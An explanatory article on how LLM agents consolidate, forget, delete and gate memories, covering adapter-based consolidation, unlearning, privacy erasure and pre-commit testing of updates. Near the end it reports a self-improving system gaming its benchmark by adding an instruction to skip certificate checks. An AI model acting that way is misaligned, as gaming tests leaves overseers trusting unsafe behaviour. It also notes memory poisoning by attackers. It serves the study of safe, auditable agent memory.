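retention rate = score on other tasks after training ÷ score on those tasks before

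If a model scores 10 per cent without a document, 60 per cent with it, and 50 per cent without it after training, then training has reproduced 40 of the 50 points the document added, a consolidation rate of 80 per cent. A method that leaves the weights unchanged has perfect retention but no consolidation, so the two figures are informative only together.

In the hardest test, a model with 14 billion weights learned 50 corrected facts one after another. The better version of Cortex reached a consolidation rate of 88.9 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best earlier method, and a retention rate of 99.8 per cent. The model correctly answered 95 per cent of direct questions about the new facts, but only 49 per cent of questions that required a further inference.

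Experience from customer service was harder to consolidate. On simulated airline and retail tasks, one model succeeded 60.3 per cent of the time without a summary of past experience and 64.7 per cent with it. After training, it reached 62.0 per cent with one version of Cortex but only 56.3 per cent with the other, below its original score without the summary. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and chose ones that clearly helped. They note that extracting and checking useful experience from an agent's everyday work is a separate problem.

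Cortex put each correction into a new adapter and froze all the earlier ones, but one experiment showed that freezing alone was not enough to protect earlier facts. With replay of questions about those facts, the model still answered over 96 per cent of them correctly after 25 further corrections. Without replay, this fell to 40.5 per cent for one version of Cortex and 8.0 per cent for the other. All the adapters were active together, so each new one changed the signals that reached the frozen ones.

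The same dependence could cause trouble when developers remove an adapter. Each adapter learns its task with all the earlier ones in place, so removing the tenth might disturb the forty that came after it. The published experiments do not test this. Developers can also merge an adapter into the model's main weights, which makes the model simpler to run. The adapter is then no longer a separate part, and they could subtract it only if they had kept a copy.

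### Choosing what is worth writing

A long-running agent sees far more than it should learn. Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, tested EVAF, a system that scores each event for surprise (how improbable the model found the text) and for relevance to the user's lasting goals. It converts each score into a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two. An event passes if the product is above 0.5, so two values of 0.7 are not enough. Once a few events have passed, EVAF trains a single adapter on them, along with replayed older events.

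Han gave small models invented histories of 200 events per user. The histories mixed the user's stable goals with distractions, temporary requests that went against those goals, and events that belonged to someone else. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Recent facts (GPT-2) | Lasting goals (GPT-2) | Recent facts (TinyLlama) | Lasting goals (TinyLlama) | Updates per 200 events |
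|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching stored text | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Training on every event | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 200 |
| EVAF | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 2 to 3 |

Search was best for facts and EVAF for goals, so an agent could use both. EVAF's advantage comes partly from how it chooses events to write, not only from writing less. In a separate experiment with GPT-2, EVAF scored 0.79, while a system that wrote just as often but chose events at random scored 0.59.

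The result did not hold for a larger model, Mistral-7B, where random choice scored 0.69 and EVAF scored 0.36. Han found that each update trained this model too hard. Reducing the training steps per update from five to two raised EVAF's score to 0.80. With one step it reached 0.92, but the model got the worst possible score for contamination by another person's events. EVAF also showed no clear improvement on a test of discarding outdated memories.

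EVAF selects for importance, much as brains seem to, and does not check whether an event is true or whether the model has understood it. It might well select the customer's remark that there was no need to keep asking, because the remark is unexpected and seems to express a lasting preference.

PEAM (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), an agent that plays *Minecraft*, does have such a check. It can learn from an attempt only after feedback from the game shows that the attempt succeeded or that a later one corrected the mistake. It then ranks skills by how often it will need them and how reliably they work, and marks down those that duplicate or might disturb existing ones.

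The agent consolidates a highly ranked skill when it starts failing unusually often. PEAM compares the failure rate in the last ten attempts with the rate in an earlier ten:

Z = (recent rate − earlier rate) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/10 + 1/10))

Here p is the failure rate over all twenty attempts, and consolidation starts when Z exceeds about 1.64. If failures rise from two to five, Z is 1.41, and the rise could easily be chance. If they rise from two to six, Z is 1.83 and consolidation starts.

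PEAM has separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat. After the agent learned all three in that order, Guo and colleagues measured how much of its early crafting ability it had lost.

| Where the agent stored new skills | Crafting ability lost |
|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each category | None measured |
| One shared adapter | 32.4% |
| Weights protected by elastic weight consolidation | 43.3% |
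| All the model's weights, without protection | 78.5% |

The result in the first row follows almost directly from the design, because training in combat never changes the crafting adapter and the agent uses only one adapter at a time. Cortex, by contrast, keeps all of its adapters active. Skills within a category still share an adapter, so they could interfere with one another.

PEAM succeeded in 23 of 33 attempts, compared with 18 for an agent that looked up skills stored as text. PEAM also used 85 per cent fewer tokens per task, since it didn't have to read the stored skills each time.

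### Separate parts and mixed changes

Most of these systems keep new memories in a separate part, but they differ in how much that part contains and how long it stays separate.

| System | What starts consolidation | What it selects | Where it writes | What developers can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | A new task | Everything in the task | All the model's weights | Nothing separately; they can restore a saved copy |
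| Google's sleep method | A set number of steps | What the faster block has learned, then the most useful dreams | A new expert, as well as the faster block's own weights | The expert, until its block next updates |
| CLAM | A new session | Whatever its learned gate lets through | One adapter for the whole history | The whole adapter |
| Cortex | A new document | Likely uses of the document | A new adapter for each update | One update, until someone folds it in; side effects unknown |
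| EVAF | Enough selected events | Surprising events related to the user's goals | One adapter for all updates | The whole adapter |
| PEAM | A rise in failures | Useful, reliable skills | One adapter for each category | One category of skills |

Dividing what the agent learns into smaller parts makes removal more precise. If the agent had one adapter for refunds and another for missing parcels, the shop could remove the refund habit and lose only what the agent had learned about refunds. But networks generalise by sharing weights, so an agent that keeps refunds and parcels apart may miss what they have in common.

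Removal also depends on knowing which part to remove. Guo and colleagues warn that experience stored in weights may be harder to inspect than text, and that a faulty check could reinforce bad behaviour. They recommend a clear log of which experiences went into each adapter. Without one, a shop with dozens of adapters might have to test the agent with each one removed in turn to find the source of the refund habit.

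## Can a machine be made to forget?

The shop might want its agent to forget something for three reasons. Old notes may be crowding out more useful ones, a fact such as a customer's address may have changed, or a customer may have asked the shop to erase something. A method that achieves one of these aims can fail at another or work against it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes forgetting from deleting. Forgetting makes a memory less likely to come up while some version of it stays in storage, whereas deleting changes what the system holds.

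### Letting memories fade

Some systems keep memory useful with a decay rule modelled on the human forgetting curve. *MemoryBank* (2023), which describes a memory for AI companions, uses this one:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is the memory's current strength, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The time since the last recall is t, and S sets how slowly the memory fades. Each recall resets t to 0 and increases S, so memories that the agent uses often stay strong. The software can rank weaker memories lower or drop them.

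Suppose the shop's agent has a note that one lamp can catch fire with a bulb of more than 40 watts. If S is 10 days and nobody asks about the lamp for 30 days, R falls to e^(−3), or about 0.05. The warning is still true and important, but it has lost 95 per cent of its strength. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) uses the same formula and classes a memory as forgotten once R falls to 0.05. The warning would need an S of about 122 days to stay above 0.05 for a year without being recalled.

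SuperLocalMemory raises S for important memories, so a high enough importance score could preserve the warning. *FadeMem* (2026) also adjusts the decay rate for importance, but it removes memories that go unused for longer than a set number of days. A warning about a rare danger could easily go unused for that long.

The human forgetting curve gives this formula little support. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes human forgetting as close to exponential, but an exponential curve fitted Ebbinghaus's own results badly. Like Anderson and Schooler's account, the basic rule also ignores how much harm losing a memory would do. Developers could exempt warnings from decay, or let R affect only the order of search results, so that asking about the lamp would still bring up the warning.

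Decay alone does not erase anything either. Ding and colleagues point out that a faded record is still in storage and the right query can retrieve it, much as light reactivated the silent engrams in amnesic mice.

### When the facts change

Decay is also too slow for facts that change suddenly. For example, the memory of a customer's old address still has nearly full strength the day after they move. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps such outdated memories. In the main experiment, repeated 50 times, the agent had to choose a suitable tool for each of 160 tasks. At one stage, the tool that had worked before became the wrong choice, though the tasks looked much the same. A second experiment used real data files, and a third used people's changing preferences.

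| Type of memory | Tools | Real files | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| Append-only: adds new memories and keeps all the old ones active | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| TEPA: withdraws memories that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

The figures are success rates after the facts reversed. In all three experiments, an agent with append-only memory did worse than an agent with no memory. TEPA did much better in the tool and file experiments, but over the whole preference experiment it did no better than the agent with no memory. Simple programs made the choices in these experiments, so the results isolate the effect of the memory but do not show how far outdated notes would mislead a language model.

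TEPA labels each memory with its subject and counts the later observations that agree or conflict with it. It then estimates how likely the memory is to be valid:

estimate = (agreements + 1) ÷ (agreements + conflicts + 2)

TEPA withdraws a memory if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A memory with 20 agreements would need 49 conflicts to reach that point, so a second rule withdraws it sooner if only about a third of recent results support it.

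Replacing an old memory with a new one failed in the tool experiment, scoring 0.210, because that method saved only successes and so kept the old memory until the agent happened to find the new tool. In another test, which stated the new facts outright, replacement matched TEPA at 0.890. The shop can therefore overwrite an address when a customer supplies a new one, but it needs something like TEPA's counts to detect that a courier has moved its pickup point without announcing it. TEPA also has to recognise when two memories concern the same subject, and it scored only 0.040 on questions that required linking several facts.

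Outdated memories mislead language models too. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test with 74 questions in which the prompt always included the current fact. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly when the prompt also included an unrelated memory, but only 33 when an outdated version of the fact replaced that memory, even though the prompt indicated which statement was newer. The accuracy of Qwen3, a later model, fell only from 100 to 88 per cent, so better models may be less susceptible but not immune.

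A model allowed to delete outdated facts may also delete facts it should keep. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model compared each new fact with the five most similar stored facts and decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete each stored fact. For 13 per cent of the facts, a search afterwards returned no version, because the model had deleted facts that the new one did not affect.

Keeping old versions but ranking them lower seems safer than overwriting them. *MoM* (2026) reports that a system that did this gave outdated answers 4 to 7 per cent of the time. With Mem0, which overwrites, the rate rose from 44 to 59 per cent as the history grew about 40-fold. Mem0 had also registered only 8.6 per cent of the changes, so overwriting was not the only cause. TEPA moves withdrawn memories to an archive, so that people can audit them and the system can restore them if the facts change back. However, a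 customer who asks for erasure does not want the memories kept in an archive.

### What survives when the shop deletes a message

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased. Few of the works on agents that Ding and colleagues surveyed deal with forgetting, and those that do usually let memories decay. The survey also cites a benchmark on which current systems scored 3 per cent for updating the entries affected by a change.

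Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent a door code so that the courier can leave a parcel inside, and later asks the shop to delete the message. By then, the agent may have written the code into a summary of the day and copied it from there into the customer's profile. The search index stores a list of numbers for each entry, from which an attacker can largely reconstruct the text. The database may keep the deleted message in an unused part of its file, and last night's backup contains everything.

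Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much of this survives. They planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten very long conversations, and had a language model summarize each session and record facts about it. The model copied the exact secret into its notes in 60 cases. The researchers then deleted the original messages in different ways and gave an attacker all the files and the current encryption keys.

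| Method of deletion | Secrets that leaked, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Destroying the message's own encryption key | 67 |
| Linera, which links the keys of messages and notes | 0 |

Some of the leaks revealed only the topic of the secret. Linera computes each note's key from the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote the note. If the shop destroys the key to the door-code message, nobody can compute the keys to the summary or the profile, even for copies in old backups, so the software does not have to find those copies first. Ameur and colleagues also found that the version of Mem0 they examined writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

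Linera's drawback is that it also destroys notes that contain nothing about the deleted message, if the model had the message in view when it wrote them. If people delete a random fraction p of all messages, a note based on f messages survives with this probability:

(1 − p)^f

When people delete 1 per cent of messages, a note based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has only a 37 per cent chance. In the experiment, deleting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 73.0 per cent of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. Designers face a trade-off, because condensing many episodes together produced better lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the original messages eases this trade-off. Losing the session notes halved the quality of the agent's answers, but rewriting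 them from the surviving messages restored it.

An attacker without access to an agent's files can sometimes recover a deleted secret by asking the agent for it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then deleted the original record with matching agents that had never seen it. One direct question recovered the secret from about two thirds of the first group and from none of the second. These agents were designed to keep a word-for-word summary, so the result shows what a leftover copy can reveal, but not how often ordinary systems leave one.

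In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used model-written summaries, and these often omitted the secret. When the researchers deleted only the raw record, about 20 per cent of the secrets were still recoverable. This fell to zero in 50 cases when they also rewrote, removed or redacted the summary.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge from weights?

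None of these methods helps once the shop has trained the conversation into an adapter or the model itself. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data without training the whole model again. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the name for methods that aim at a strict standard. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, unlearning is exact when these two procedures produce the same distribution of models:

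Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D without F)

The standard compares distributions because training involves chance and can produce a slightly different model each time. Approximate unlearning allows a small, stated difference.

Unlearning must remove the data's effect on a model's behavior, as well as the model's ability to describe the data. Suppose a shop tries to make its agent unlearn the conversations that taught it to pay refunds without asking. The unlearning has failed if the agent can no longer describe those conversations but still pays refunds without asking, and a model trained without them would not.

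Most methods for language models fall short of this standard. A common one, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model makes larger errors on the unwanted data. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on other data to limit the damage. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested six methods in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. All six lowered accuracy on the data the model was meant to forget, but a short period of further training often restored most of the lost accuracy.

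The model might have relearned the data, but other experiments suggest that it had kept much of what it seemed to lose. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining models on a small part of the forgotten material also brought back knowledge of the rest. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even training on harmless data can revive forgotten content. The risk is especially high for an agent that keeps consolidating, since the shop could make it unlearn a conversation in March and accidentally revive that conversation with routine training in April.

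*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate methods leave the information in a model's intermediate layers, even when its answers suggest that the information is gone. More forceful unlearning can damage other knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that six leading methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to harm the model's general abilities. Xu and colleagues found one case of forgetting that seemed permanent and limited to its target, so the goal may be possible. But they note that performance often declines severely when a model has to handle one request after another, as the shop's model would.

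Keeping material out of training works better than trying to remove it later. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had never trained on a topic needed several times as much further training to learn it as a model that had been trained on it and then made to unlearn it. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a topic during the original training adds more protection. Both papers study whole areas of knowledge, but the shop can apply the same principle to a door code by never training its model on it.

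### Storage that makes deletion checkable

Exact unlearning is impractical for a large model but feasible for a small adapter if the base model never saw the customer's conversation. The shop can replace the adapter with one trained on the remaining conversations, if it has kept them and a list of the conversations used to train the old one. Having several adapters makes this harder, because replaying earlier facts, as in Cortex, might leave a fact in other adapters after the one that held it is deleted.

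| Where the door code may survive | How to erase it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log and backups | Delete the text and its leftovers, or destroy the encryption key | Search the files for the code, or confirm that no copy of the key remains |
| Notes | Delete or rewrite every note the model wrote with the message in view | Follow the recorded sources and read the notes |
| Search index | Rebuild it from the surviving text | Compare its entries with that text |
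| Adapter | Delete it and train a new one without the conversation | Inspect the list of training data |
| Model's weights | Restore a copy from before the training, or retrain without the conversation | Inspect the training records; behaviour alone cannot prove removal |

The shop can therefore check deletion most easily if it stores personal details as text, bases each note on few messages, records the sources of every note, and keeps customers' conversations out of the model's weights. The check is only as reliable as those records. Linera leaked nothing when it counted everything in the model's context as a source, but it leaked the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets when it counted only the three most similar items.

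Questioning the agent is a useful extra test, but a clean result can mislead. Saleh and colleagues found that 77 of one model's 104 replies contained the secret, but their scoring program counted none of them because they were in an unexpected format. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing a model cannot show that information has gone from the whole system, and that later updates may bring it back. The shop would need to question the agent again after restoring a backup or consolidating new experience.

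## Which parallels between brains and machines hold?

Several developers modelled their agents' forgetting on the human forgetting curve, but the curve proved a poor guide to what an agent should forget. Other ideas borrowed from the brain may be better founded. Researchers can judge each one by asking whether brains and machines face the same problem, whether they solve it in the same way, and whether a machine works better with the borrowed feature than without it. They answer the last question with an ablation, switching off one part of a system and measuring what changes. The experiments that disrupted ripples in sleeping rats used the same logic.

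### Six borrowed mechanisms in one system

The broadest test comes from Microsoft. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, describe a memory system with six mechanisms that they trace to the brain:

- Consolidation: every six hours, the software removes near-duplicates and can merge related records into summaries.
- Forgetting: records lose importance with age, and the software drops unimportant ones that resemble many others.
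- Maturation: a new summary stays "silent" for about a week before a search can return it.
- Reconsolidation: for an hour after the agent retrieves a record, new information can change it.
- Knowledge graph: the software links records that concern the same people or things.
- Hybrid retrieval: the agent searches by similarity and also follows those links.

One benchmark used 120,000 events, such as comments and status changes, from about 13,000 reports of problems with Microsoft's code editor. The system had to keep the events that later activity would refer to. Its precision was 97.2 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for keeping everything, and it shrank the store by 58 per cent. Most of the improvement came from removing duplicates. The benchmark measured only which events the system kept, and didn't test whether they helped an agent do better work.

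The other benchmark, LongMemEval, did measure answers. It asks 500 questions about long chat histories, here with about 50 sessions each.

| What the system did with the history | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Kept everything and searched it | 78.4% |
| Removed near-duplicates | 76.8% |
| Removed near-duplicates and used reconsolidation | 75.8% |
| Removed near-duplicates and used the knowledge graph | 74.8% |
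| Cut the store to about 10,000 tokens | 57.0% |
| Merged related records into summaries | 48.4% |

No version beat keeping everything. The small differences in the first four rows could be due to chance, but the last two drops are far too large for that. With histories of 475 sessions, the system scored 70.1 per cent when it could keep 200,000 tokens, close to the 71.2 per cent for plain search, but only 38.8 per cent when it could keep 25,000.

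Reconsolidation and the graph therefore added little, but the chat histories were a poor test of reconsolidation because they contain no contradictions to resolve. The researchers did not test maturation. They ran every experiment with all memories at full strength, since no memory in the benchmark comes up repeatedly over weeks. They also point out that they designed the system for repetitive work, and chats repeat little.

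Microsoft's software treats repeated records as redundant. This mechanism helped most, but it is also one of the least brain-like. Mice kept the memory of the place they had visited more often, so repetition seems to strengthen a memory in the brain.

### What happens without a nightly rewrite

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) makes a stronger case for offline consolidation. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, with a memory that could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. It later answered 76 per cent of questions about the conversations correctly when it had rewritten its memory every night, compared with 14 per cent when the memory held only the latest messages that fitted. The experiment did not include an agent that could search the full record, so it shows the value of consolidation only when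 space is short.

Zou also tested Hoel's 2021 proposal that dreams distort the day's events so that the brain does not overfit to them. Zou corrupted between 5 and 40 per cent of the messages before each rewrite, but no type of corruption helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks. Passages from *Moby-Dick* did no consistent harm, because the model filtered them out as irrelevant. Plausible false details cut recall to 60 per cent at the highest corruption rate, and the agent often stored the false version even when another message contained the true one.

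Adding dreams helped Behrouz and colleagues' model, but the training favoured useful dreams, whereas Zou's distortions were not selected for usefulness.

The agent did avoid one human error. When it studied lists of related words, it never falsely remembered the missing word that connected them. According to Zou, this is because the agent cannot read back a word it never wrote down.

*SCM* (2026) reports a much smaller ablation, in which an agent had to recall 22 facts after a short conversation. It recalled all 22 with the full system, 20 without consolidation and 18 when the software treated everything as equally important. Switching off dreaming or forgetting didn't affect recall, but without forgetting the store grew from 24 items to 72.

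### A verdict on each parallel

| Parallel | Same problem? | Same mechanism? | Does it help machines? | What it implies for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow stores | Yes: new learning can damage old | Partly: a machine's fast store can be an exact record | Often: search plus an adapter beat search alone | People can read and edit a text store, but not the weights |
| Replay | Yes, when a model trains its weights | Partly: both revisit old material, but software can replay exact copies | Yes: without it, Cortex lost most of its earlier facts | Developers must keep old examples, which complicates erasure |
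| Offline consolidation | Partly: software can record and reorganise at the same time | No for notes, loosely for weights | Yes when space is short, but repeated rewriting can do harm | It can provide an inspection point |
| Selection by importance | Yes: neither can keep everything equally available | Partly: both can use surprise, reward and repetition | Sometimes: the benefit varies with the model and the signal | Truth needs a separate check |
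| Synaptic weakening | Partly: both need to reduce clutter | No: software lowers a search score | Little evidence, mostly from defences against planted memories | People can undo it, but it does not erase anything |
| Reconsolidation | Yes: facts change | No: software can edit a record at any time | Updating helps; tying updates to recall has shown no clear benefit | Every recall could become an unreviewed edit |
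| Decay | Partly: old information is often less useful | No: only the shape of the curve is similar | It saves space but can lose rare warnings | A faded record still exists |

The parallel between fast and slow stores is the best supported, because catastrophic forgetting is a real problem for machines. But memories age differently in brains and machines. Damage to the hippocampus tends to spare old memories, which suggests that the slow store holds them well. *Route to Remember* (2026) found nearly the reverse in a language model. Memory in the weights worked best for recent material and faded as facts aged, and the model could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The paper proposes answering from the weights and then checking the answer against a text store.

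Machines, like brains, can select memories by importance, and they share the main weakness of this method, which is that a harmful memory can rank as important. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that counts how many separate episodes led to the same lesson. One lesson that recurred often was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back less than full. It was harmful because the agent assumed that a full page held 20 items when it held 5, so the agent stopped after the first page.

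Rare lessons were valuable. Of the 191 lessons the system kept for one model, 144 each came from a single episode. Giving the model all 191 raised its success rate by 9.5 percentage points, while a 12-rule summary raised it by 2.9. A weaker model did best with about 29 selected lessons, so the best number of lessons depends on the model as well as the memory.

The closest counterpart to synaptic weakening is a system that repairs an agent's memory after an attacker has planted false entries. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which slightly disturbs every entry, gradually lowers the search scores of entries that respond abnormally, and lets the scores of useful entries recover. Without the recovery step, the agent did worse on ordinary tasks. The process loosely resembles sleep that weakens most synapses and spares the strongest, but the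 software is changing a number in a search formula.

### Is looking something up the same as remembering it?

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, object that most agents have only the fast half of the brain's memory system. An agent that saves notes is like a person who keeps a diary, however good, without absorbing its lessons. Without the diary, the person is no better than before. Xu and colleagues argue that this can limit how well an agent handles new combinations of things it has encountered separately.

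Suppose the shop sells 100 products and has its own rule for packing any two of them together. That makes 4,950 pairs. The agent's store contains worked examples for a share s of the pairs, and it always gets those right. For the others, the model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and it succeeds with probability a. Its overall accuracy is then:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × a

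To reach a target accuracy T, the shop must store at least this share of all pairs:

s = (T − a) ÷ (1 − a)

If the target is 90 per cent and the model gets half of the unseen pairs right, the shop needs examples of 80 per cent of the pairs, or 3,960. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of products. A model that learned the packing rule could need far fewer examples, because the number would depend on how complicated the rule is.

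One of the argument's two assumptions is that the model stays below the target on unseen pairs however good the retrieved examples are. If a reaches 90 per cent, the required share falls to zero and the theorem no longer gives either method an advantage. Xu and colleagues accept this and say their claim about performance would fail in any field where a model with fixed weights kept matching one that updates its weights, given equal resources. The DAIR.AI Academy reproduces a more strongly worded abstract, under the title *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo*, which describes a limit that no increase in context size or retrieval quality can overcome. The current paper does not support a claim that absolute.

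The other assumption is that training finds the rule, which language models often fail to do. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model descriptions of invented celebrities. The model could almost always go from a description back to the name when the descriptions were in its context, but almost never after ordinary training on the same text. Having the text in context also worked better than training in a preliminary test with new combinations of rules, the kind of task the theorem is about. Training worked as well, and sometimes better, when the researchers first had the model write out what followed from the facts and added this to the training data.

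Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to 18 models. Training worked better than examples in context for new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on different languages. Xu and colleagues consider *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) the most direct evidence, but its trained module writes extra advice for an agent that also keeps notes, so it supports combining the two kinds of memory more than replacing one with the other. In the *Minecraft* experiment by Guo and colleagues, separate adapters did better than looking up stored skills, which succeeded in 18 of 33 attempts. The other ways of writing to the weights did no better than lookup. Elastic weight consolidation succeeded in 17 attempts, one shared adapter in 16 and unrestricted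 training in 14.

Zhang and colleagues found that raw episodes often beat condensed notes. Both are text, so the finding does not refute the theorem, and it supports the complaint that rewriting notes is not the same as absorbing them. But it also shows how much an agent can lose when it condenses experience, and training on the condensed lessons would not restore the lost details.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm suggests that training and lookup do different jobs. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) trained adapters on the behaviour of a model that could look up its past attempts at reaching for a cube. Training on the lessons as well as the movements added 1 percentage point, which could be chance, though the test was too small to rule out a useful effect. Letting one of the trained models look up the past attempts added 34 points. Tu tentatively suggests that the adapters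 learned the correction that was right on average, while lookup supplied the correction for the current situation. On a harder task, lookup had no clear advantage.

This resembles Sun and colleagues' theory that the neocortex should absorb what is predictable and leave the rest in the hippocampus. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland (2025), also argue for keeping episodes after training, because a model can retrieve and use them for purposes nobody foresaw during training.

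### What software can do and brains cannot

A written record, like a diary, is the better kind of memory for controlling an agent because other people can read it. Brains keep no such record, though people can check a memory against an external one, such as a photograph. An agent's software can store exactly what the agent saw. It can also copy the whole system, try an update on the copy, and restore the earlier version if the update goes badly.

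Tu's experiment depended on these abilities. Tu froze the store of past attempts, attached it to the original model and to four differently trained versions, and used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the store did not change during the main test. Neuroscientists cannot copy one rat's memories into five others, so they usually have to compare different animals. Even testing a memory can change it, for example by starting extinction.

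Control over machine memory therefore depends largely on features that brains lack. A reviewer can check a note against an exact record of what happened. Developers can test an update on a copy to look for harm before it reaches customers, and they can reverse it by restoring a saved version. None of this requires replay, decay or sleep. A more brain-like design could reduce control if it blended episodes into shared weights, discarded the originals or changed a memory every time the agent recalled it.

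Ordinary computing offers a different model for managing memory. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that computers move and discard data by explicit rules and signal when they run short of space. Memory in files has similar advantages. AAIF's *Agent memory* notes that people can inspect and edit files directly and keep a history of versions.

These advantages disappear if developers don't maintain them. Jayaram and colleagues found that an earlier version of IBM's software silently dropped part of the provenance whenever it merged lessons, including the number of lessons supporting each rule. The software now checks that the counts add up before and after every merge. Records also need to show who wrote them. AAIF warns that an agent's own inference can gain undue authority if it is stored unmarked among human-approved instructions. If the shop's agent saved "Customer has approved automatic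 refunds" in the same file as the managers' refund policy, a later session might treat both as policy.

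## Can an update be tested before it becomes permanent?

When the agent writes "Customer has approved automatic refunds", the shop's software could hold the note as a candidate update, a proposed change that has no lasting effect yet, and test how the agent behaves with it before adding it to memory. Programmers have long tried software changes on a separate copy and added them to the main version, or "committed" them, only if the tests pass. Researchers have built gates of this kind for agents' notes and measured how well they work. Developers can also test changed weights, but they can't read the weights to see what the model learned.

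### From proposal to rollback

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into four steps: diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and implementing it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also covers what should happen afterwards, when developers may have to contain or undo a change. Together these steps suggest committing an update in stages, which could work for both notes and weights.

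| Stage | Notes in a memory store | Adapter or model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent writes a note and links it to the raw episode | Training produces a new version, with a list of the data behind it |
| Isolate | The software keeps the note where customers' sessions cannot read it | Developers keep the new version away from customers |
| Test on a copy | A copy of the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the note | The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, including safety tests |
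| Commit or reject | The gate adds, narrows or discards the note | Developers deploy the new version, retrain it on different data or discard it |
| Monitor | The software records what happens whenever the agent uses the note | Developers repeat the tests and watch the new version at work |
| Roll back | The software withdraws the note and whatever the agent derived from it | Developers remove the adapter or restore the old version |

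The inspection point falls between isolating an update and committing it. A delay alone, like the one in Google's sleep method, doesn't create one.

The agent should have no control over the tests, and the tests must reward the right behaviour. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on a system that can rewrite both its instructions and its own method of improving them. Researchers planted tasks in its benchmark that used security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, and this update passed because the benchmark rewarded it. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

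### Treating a lesson as a hypothesis

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) present the most complete gate for notes in *When Should Agents Remember?*. They first let an agent write free-form lessons after each task and checked the effects. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm in cases that only looked similar, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors also built up over time when the agent kept every lesson that improved the task it came from.

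Their system therefore makes the agent state each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. For a lesson about booking flights, these are:

- Precondition: the customer wants a round trip and has given both places and both dates.
- Behaviour: select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching.
- Expected effect: the final booking contains a valid outbound flight and a valid return flight.
- Verifier: a program that checks the booking database.

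A language model writes the lesson as a hypothesis but does not decide whether to keep it. The software applies the lesson temporarily and gives the agent three sets of test tasks, called probes, which it attempts both with and without the lesson.

| Probes | Number | What they test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-transfer | 8 | Does the lesson help in other cases it should cover? | G ≥ 0.03 |
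| Falsification | 16 | Does it cause mistakes where it should not apply, or only just applies? | P ≤ 0.05 |
| Regression | 16 | Can the agent still do what it could do before? | D ≤ 0.01 |

The verifier scores each attempt from 0 to 1. G is the average change in score on the target-transfer probes. P is the share of falsification probes on which the score falls or the expected effect does not appear. D is the average loss on the regression probes, counting any gain as zero so that an improvement on one task cannot offset a loss on another. The gate commits the lesson only if it meets all three requirements.

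The limits on harm are stricter than they look, because failing just one of the 16 falsification probes gives a failure rate of 6.25 per cent, which blocks a lesson. Completely losing the ability to do one of the 16 regression tasks also blocks it, since D is then 0.0625. The usefulness requirement is easier to meet, since solving one more of the eight target-transfer tasks raises G by 0.125.

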